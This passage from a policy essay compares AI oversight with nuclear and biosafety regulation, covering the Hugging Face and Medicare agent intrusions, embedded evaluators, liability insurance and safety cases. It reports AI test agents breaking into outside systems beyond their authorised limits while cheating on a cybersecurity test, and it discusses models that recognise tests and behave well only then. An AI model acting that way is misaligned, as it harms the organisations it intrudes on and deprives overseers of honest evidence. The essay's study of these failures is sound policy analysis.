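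One argument for the opposing reading is that the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI. So few novices finished the tasks that the 95% confidence interval included an increase of about seven percentage points, which would have doubled the success rate. Models have also improved since the trial. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis claiming that practical skill is a smaller obstacle than people assume and that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a dangerous virus. In another 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. People with some university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

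A company can act without deciding which reading is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that its next model would give attackers real help. Suppose also that such help would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median answers suggested. Releasing the model without safeguards would then cause 60 expected deaths a year. If safeguards prevented half of those deaths, and society valued each death averted at $10 million, the safeguards would be worth up to $300 million a year. The trial is a reason to lower the 5%, but one small study of older models could hardly reduce it to zero.

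Condemning the 2025 decisions because of a later result would also be outcome bias. The companies had evidence of rapid progress on written tests but no results from a good laboratory trial. Their precautions were reasonable then, but the companies should loosen them if larger trials with newer models and better-trained participants also find no effect.

These safeguards are evidence that professionals sometimes take precautions before a disaster. However, they cost little compared with a pause in training, because few customers need help with dangerous viruses. Scientists who make specialised biological AI tools have been less careful. Chan and colleagues describe a survey of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone can copy and alter them. These tools were no harder to obtain than the others. Academic rewards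 for sharing work could explain this, as could a sincere belief that openness does more good than harm.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab and its sponsors

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research.

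Two-thirds of the announced £300 million comes from two companies whose products may add to the danger. Their credits probably cost them much less than face value, and the lab can spend model credits only with the company that issued them. Researchers may build their work around those models, which would make it hard to switch.

This conflict of interest matters less than it would for a regulator, because the lab's initial job is to build defences. A scientist who uses Anthropic's model to design a vaccine has little reason to distort her results in the company's favour. The conflict would become serious if the government asked the lab whether that model was too dangerous to release. The lab's managers would know that the company could withdraw its credits and access, even if it never threatened to.

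Close ties between the government and the companies add to the concern. Reid quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. One such career move is far from enough to show capture. Britain could reduce the risk by leaving judgements about particular models to AISI, and by publicly funding the lab's essential work so that it could survive losing a sponsor.

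### The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It obtained non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

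| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later search of its records |
| Who learned of it, and when | The public on 16 July; OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July | Services Australia, by email on 10 September |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, two outside research groups and a US senator | OpenAI, Australian agencies and a parliamentary inquiry |
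| Who could halt the agents | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and all three published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Outside investigators published this figure within six weeks, which is a considerable improvement on the secrecy of INPO's nuclear inspections. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI cooperated, and it had no power to order changes.

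OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). If Hugging Face had not noticed that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the Medicare intrusion.

The Australian documents give an unusually exact timeline of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company took at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

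OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for 54 days, which is hard to judge because its staff had to search billions of agent runs. Its silence over the next 29 days is more clearly neglect, since it knew about the intrusion and needed nobody's permission to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that it should have given notice much sooner. The government's nine-day delay suggests a capacity problem. Even a well-staffed agency can lose time if nobody has decided who must be told about such a message.

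OpenAI did eventually report the Medicare intrusion, which might otherwise have stayed secret. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed it might have, and that the company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If OpenAI had cared only about its short-term reputation, it would have kept quiet about the intrusion.

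Australian law let the company decide whether to report. A five-day rule like the one in the EU's code would have required notice by about 17 August, 24 days earlier. But a deadline helps only if the law defines incidents broadly enough. SB 53's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and events that reveal a much greater risk of catastrophe, so California might not have required a report of an intrusion like this one. If the law leaves out small failures, an industry loses its best chance to learn from them, as the nuclear industry did with the stuck valve before Three Mile Island.

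Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia among the agencies that conducted the official review, although that agency's slow handling of the email was among the things the review needed to examine. The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November but not the findings behind them. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

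One recommendation is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further and promised it, along with a regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says he plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the inquiry they would welcome a duty to report. Like the DNA suppliers who want compulsory screening, each has less to lose by reporting if its competitors must report too.

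No public official had an obvious way to stop the agents in either case. Services Australia could have closed its portal and Hugging Face could have shut down its servers, but neither could halt the tests. American agencies had no authority over OpenAI comparable to the NRC's power to shut down Peach Bottom. The EU's AI Office received its powers three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. Those powers mainly concern models on the European market, so it is unclear how far they would apply to an unreleased model being tested in America.

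### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's conduct after the intrusions is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the neglect thesis. In August 2026, the company announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

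Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The company found this danger before the public could use the model, and it postponed revenue to avoid it. This decision would be unexpected if companies always put competition first.

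The pauses fit better with the prediction that people become strict just after an accident. By August, everyone could see what uncontrolled agents had done, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow development, and another intrusion would have been easy to trace to OpenAI. In the model of when officials act, the chance of being blamed had risen sharply. OpenAI also had less to lose by stopping while a leading rival was holding back some of its own work, just as the flu laboratories had less to lose by pausing together in 2012. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses.

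If another model performs badly in private tests after a year without a publicised intrusion, shelving it would be stronger evidence of lasting caution. But if the company released it instead, outsiders might never hear about the results. OpenAI has said it will resume the training it paused in September only when it is confident in its additional safeguards, and no American overseer has the authority to make it wait longer.

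## Which safeguards from nuclear power and biology could work for AI

When the NRC shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987, its owner needed the agency's permission to restart it, whereas OpenAI can end its own pause at any time. People who want outsiders to have more control over AI often look to nuclear power for a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a good defence of the research, but a lawmaker who wants to copy a particular tool also needs to know whether the conditions that made it work exist for AI.

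### How AI differs from a reactor

Engineers can estimate how often a valve in a nuclear plant will jam because they have decades of records on thousands of valves. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents, and a developer may replace a model within months, before much of a record builds up. A reactor also stays in one place, whereas if someone steals or publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computers can run copies, and no regulator can recall them. Biology is a closer comparison on this point, since an escaped virus copies itself and nobody can withdraw a genetic sequence once it is published.

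According to many of the works in Hatz's review, inspectors would struggle to detect AI development because software is intangible. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers that training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres. He adds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three capable companies worldwide, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. His answer holds only while training needs vast numbers of chips. It is also less useful for detecting what a company does inside its data centres, where OpenAI itself took weeks to find the Medicare intrusion.

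An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The evidence for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, is weaker. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by AISI, the British testing institute, which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. Testers could therefore raise a false alarm because a test was contrived, or wrongly conclude that a model is safe because it recognised the test and behaved well.

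The line between safe and dangerous uses is blurred in AI, as it was in nuclear power. The historian Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where that line lay. Governments had to negotiate the line, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

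### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability attacks the premise that people who skip a precaution bear little of the loss. The main American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. It makes reactor owners pay for harm to the public, but only up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures for an accident at one reactor:

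| Source of compensation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance on the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $16.3 billion |

Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above the total. After a severe release, owners must also waive most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

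The scheme has worked well for small losses. After Three Mile Island, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and paid about $71 million in all, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. The damage from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, and the limit for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of its risk.

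The Price-Anderson Act is better evidence about compensation than about prevention. If a company with one reactor caused a $90 billion accident, it would owe about $166 million beyond its insurance, less than 0.2% of the damage, though it would also lose the reactor. Every other owner would owe the same amount per reactor, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. This shared liability helped make the industry's own inspectorate effective, and AI companies have no similar arrangement.

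Insurance matters for AI because a company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution that halves that chance saves society $500 million a year on average, but saves the shareholders only $25 million.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to AI. Developers of frontier models would be liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so the developer alone would pay. It would be capped well above what a developer could afford alone, and developers would have to buy insurance up to the cap. Trout doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make anyone more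 careful.

If the developer in the example had to buy $200 billion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be $200 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $100 million. That saving is four times the developer's incentive without insurance, but only a fifth of the benefit to society. Insurance could also correct overconfidence. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, but with insurance they would have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk every year, whatever they believed.

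An insurer will lower the premium for a precaution only if it can tell that the precaution works. Trout expects insurers to trace how a disaster might happen, inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. He thinks they would cooperate, as nuclear insurers did, because no single insurer could cover such losses. In nuclear power, one pool writes all the liability insurance. But while nuclear insurers can inspect the same reactor for 40 years, an AI insurer would have to reassess a developer with each new model, using tests that the model might recognise.

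Causation would also be harder to prove for AI than for nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. Investigators can usually trace radioactive material to a plant. If a terrorist used three chatbots and a textbook to make a virus, a court might never learn which of them mattered. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, but they would still have to show that its model contributed to the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A statute could help by requiring developers to keep records of what their models did, and by letting courts presume that any records a developer failed to keep would have counted against it.

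Some losses are too large for any insurer. Ten million deaths, valued at $10 million each, would be a loss of $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Trout would leave such losses to the government as insurer of last resort, and he does not claim that insurance can replace regulation. Compulsory insurance therefore looks most useful for losses of up to a few hundred billion dollars, such as those from an attack on a power grid, and much less useful for a pandemic.

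California has begun to test how far existing law reaches. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant. Having similar inspectors at AI companies would challenge the premise that no institution corrects professionals' incentives. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

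Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

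Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is much stronger. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff moved into the company in October, with no financial dependence on Anthropic and no shares in it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's terms, which are more restrictive than METR's terms at Anthropic:

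| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model design | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Whom they may talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must know before serious talks with others |
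| What they may publish | Their own findings, with no company veto | Two reports; points from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| What the company may remove | Material in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Both groups are allowed to tell the public if deletions have weakened their reports. This right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less.

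Thezvi welcomed OpenAI's agreements but concluded they did not meet Altman's pledge. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described METR's assessment as narrower than the one METR had proposed.

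The companies have a legitimate reason for some limits, since an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But the same information may show whether a model is dangerous. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, provided the contract sets a deadline so that a company cannot delay a report until nobody cares about it.

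METR's earlier work suggests that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from what the report disclosed, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. All four companies had agreed to take part, so this record is weak evidence of how evaluation would work at a company that wants to hide something.

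Evaluation teams may also be too small to find the problems. Mother Jones reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face intrusion spent six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or overconfident. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams with decades of experience.

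Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also work for a government that can act on what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. A public body could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large developers, much as the NRC charges the companies it regulates. Until then, embedded evaluators add information and expertise to AI oversight but have no authority to act on what they find.

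### Routine reports and protection for whistleblowers

An engineer who doubts that a model is safe may put her job at risk by saying so. Anonymous reporting and laws against retaliation are meant to reduce the risk to people who give warnings. In the *Crying wolf* studies, people were more willing to warn when they could stay anonymous.

The warning model helps explain how anonymity could work even though it also removes the credit for being right. Suppose blame for a false alarm and credit for a correct warning are each worth 1 to the engineer, and the satisfaction of giving an honest warning is worth 0.1. She then warns only if she puts the risk above 45%. If an anonymous channel removes nine-tenths of both the blame and the credit, the satisfaction is enough to offset the remaining blame, so she reports any risk, however small. The drawback is that she and her colleagues may send in hundreds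 of trivial reports, which someone has to sort.

Companies could also ask for warnings routinely. Every three months, each engineer might estimate the chance that the company's systems will cause serious harm in the next year and give the main reason for that estimate. An outside body could collect the answers and send a summary to the directors and the regulator. Worried engineers would then not have to decide whether to raise an alarm, and their colleagues could not mistake their silence for agreement.

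The estimates themselves might not be very reliable. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticised a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Directors would learn more from a sudden rise in the estimates, or from several people giving similar reasons, than from the average.

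Nuclear power offers some evidence that whistleblower protection helps but may not be enough. Since 1978, American law has barred nuclear companies from punishing employees who raise safety concerns, and the Labor Department can order a company to reinstate them. In the 1990s, George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, complained that workers were moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the plant's licence allowed. His managers resisted for years. After he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the press, the agency kept the plant's reactors shut and made the owner hire outsiders to monitor how it treated employees who raised concerns. The law did not prevent retaliation, but the NRC's power over the reactors gave the owner a strong reason to change.

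Aviation has a gentler system, in which NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other staff since 1976 and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if people report them within ten days. Reporting to NASA is safer than reporting to the regulator because NASA cannot punish anyone. AI companies could adopt this approach with little change. Hatz describes a proposal for developers to decide in advance which events they must report. This would leave managers less room to argue afterwards that an embarrassing event did not count.

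California's SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its specific protections cover only employees who work on the most serious risks, and only what they tell the authorities or certain people inside the company, not what they tell independent evaluators.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, a case that shows why that omission matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a company may properly dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets. But one of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true,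 the dismissals made the evaluators' work harder, whether or not they were justified. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission would remove much of the doubt.

### Safety cases and numerical limits

NRC staff in effect required proof of danger before they would shut the Davis-Besse plant, which closed in 2002. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer may not go ahead until a regulator accepts it. This helps if disasters seldom occur within a career, because the developer has to think about a disaster without having seen one. It also gives engineers visible work to show for their caution.

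Belfield suggests that governments could require a safety case before a company trains a frontier model, as they do before a company builds a nuclear plant. One proposal Hatz reviewed, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Those risks are hard to estimate because almost nothing comparable has happened.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of catastrophes, including ones that have never happened. It divides catastrophes into those people have seen, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed stories of possible disasters, including some that nobody had imagined before. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process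 as the technology changes.

American terrorism insurance already includes an exercise of this kind. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta. It gave them the wind speed and the weight of explosive. Although no such attack had ever happened, insurers could count the buildings and workers downwind.

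In its simplest form, the expected yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose AI agents cause ten incidents a year, costing $1 million each. A company that looks only at this record would expect to lose $10 million a year. If underwriters then add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a hypothetical disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss rises by $100 million a year, ten times the estimate based on past incidents.

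Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently, because an underwriter who helped to invent a vivid disaster might come to believe in it. They also expect detailed stories to calm some fears, since each extra step is something that might not happen. However, the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, with no history of similar events to check them against.

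Those judgements are a poor basis for very strict limits, because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose a regulator limits the yearly risk of a catastrophe to 1 in a million, and a developer's safety case puts the risk at that figure. If the case has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, or eleven times the limit. The same 1% chance would matter less with a limit of 1 in 1,000. Even if the risk in the unsound case were 1 in 20, the overall risk would be only about one and a half times the limit. But the public may reasonably refuse to accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, in which case nobody can yet show that the system is safe enough.

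Regulators could set limits on smaller failures that developers can count, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a violation, which is feasible with software. But if the agent behaves well in 99% of the tasks because it recognises them as tests, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and 300 tasks without a violation support a limit of just 1 in 100. The developer also wouldn't know which 300 they were. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are often a poor guide to behaviour in other settings, and that the problem gets worse when several agents work together.

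Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its contractors had recently completed a safety case. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had missed the danger partly because everyone assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A critic whose job is to find flaws can help prevent this. METR played that role when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report and pointed out that the argument left out a way in which AI research could speed up substantially. But Anthropic did not need METR's approval to carry on, and a safety case places no real limit on a developer unless a regulator can reject it.

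### Duties on agencies, and plans agreed in advance

Officials seldom have to explain why they did not look into a catastrophic risk. Phillips-Robins proposes an executive order that would require every relevant American agency to submit a yearly plan to the White House. Each plan would list the catastrophic risks in the agency's field, give experts' estimates of their probability and size, and suggest what the agency or Congress should do. The Energy Department, for instance, would have to say how AI agents might disrupt the electricity grid. He also proposes non-binding principles advising agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

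The yearly plans would counter two premises of the neglect thesis by giving officials visible work to show for thinking about prevention and by allowing Congress and the public to correct an agency that had done too little. The plans would also record what officials knew and why they did or did not act, which would help later investigators tell neglect from a considered decision.

The main danger is that planning becomes empty paperwork. Phillips-Robins notes that an existing order requires agencies to hold yearly meetings on their priorities, and that these meetings have become routine and have little effect. An agency that lacks expertise could resubmit last year's plan with a new date. Legislation would be harder to undo than an executive order, which the next president can revoke. Congress took a step in this direction with a 2022 law that requires an assessment of global catastrophic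 risks every ten years, which may be often enough for asteroids but is much too slow for AI.

Plans for responding to incidents would address the lack of capacity more directly. Mengesha's proposed registry would start with a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control but does not then improve itself. Each plan would state what would trigger a response and what resources the organisation had set aside. Officials might then find that two organisations were each relying on the other to shut down the same servers. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

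The companies could be more willing to act if they knew one another's plans. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to share the cost of avoiding a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how close the danger point was, even among people who wanted it to succeed. An AI company has less to fear from stopping at a certain point if it knows its rivals will stop there too.

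How well such plans work depends on whether people practise them. Since Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants have had to rehearse their emergency plans with state and local authorities every two years, while federal observers look for weaknesses. In October 2019, an international index of epidemic readiness ranked the United States first and Britain second, but within two years both had suffered very high death tolls from COVID-19. Having laboratories and written plans did not ensure that leaders would use them. A simple drill might still have helped Services Australia, which took nine days to get OpenAI's email to the officials who needed it.

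### Objections to borrowing these tools

These tools could give guesses a false air of precision. An official who reads that a risk is "1 in 40,000" may forget that three people guessed the inputs. This is a serious problem for estimates of total risk, as WASH-1400 showed, but it matters less for comparisons between two safeguards. Regulators can also require a range and a written explanation instead of a single figure. Officials who refuse to use numbers still have to judge risk, because allowing a project implicitly treats its risk as acceptable.

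Large companies might welcome rules that smaller ones cannot afford. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of sales for a company selling $20 billion a year, but half the sales of one selling $100 million. Belfield proposes applying the rules only above a threshold of computing power that few companies reach, and raising the threshold over time. This protects most small firms, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. It also would not cover a small model that is dangerous because it specialises in biology. Safety rules can also benefit incumbents by making a technology respectable. Röhrlich describes how the American "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, which led to international nuclear inspections, also helped to legitimise nuclear power despite its risks.

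Delaying the release of a useful AI model can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives a month by speeding up medical research, and requiring a safety case delays its release by six months. The delay would then result in 6,000 preventable deaths. It is justified only if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by more than 0.06 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a model with dangerous abilities but very unlikely for most others, so a regulator should be able to clear the others quickly. The companies that can best estimate the benefits would also profit from a quick release, so the regulator needs its own estimates of the benefits and the reduction in risk.

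Other critics worry that preparing for catastrophes takes attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and unfair hiring decisions. Some of the tools would help with both. Reporting rules that cover an intrusion like the one at Medicare would inform its victims and show investigators how a larger failure might begin. Insurers would have reason to care about frequent small losses as well as rare large ones. But a safety case about engineered viruses doesn't help someone a hiring program has wrongly rejected, and few people have the skills to assess either. A government with few specialists could reasonably start with incident reporting, which needs less expertise than a safety case and would supply some of the failure data that insurers and regulators lack.
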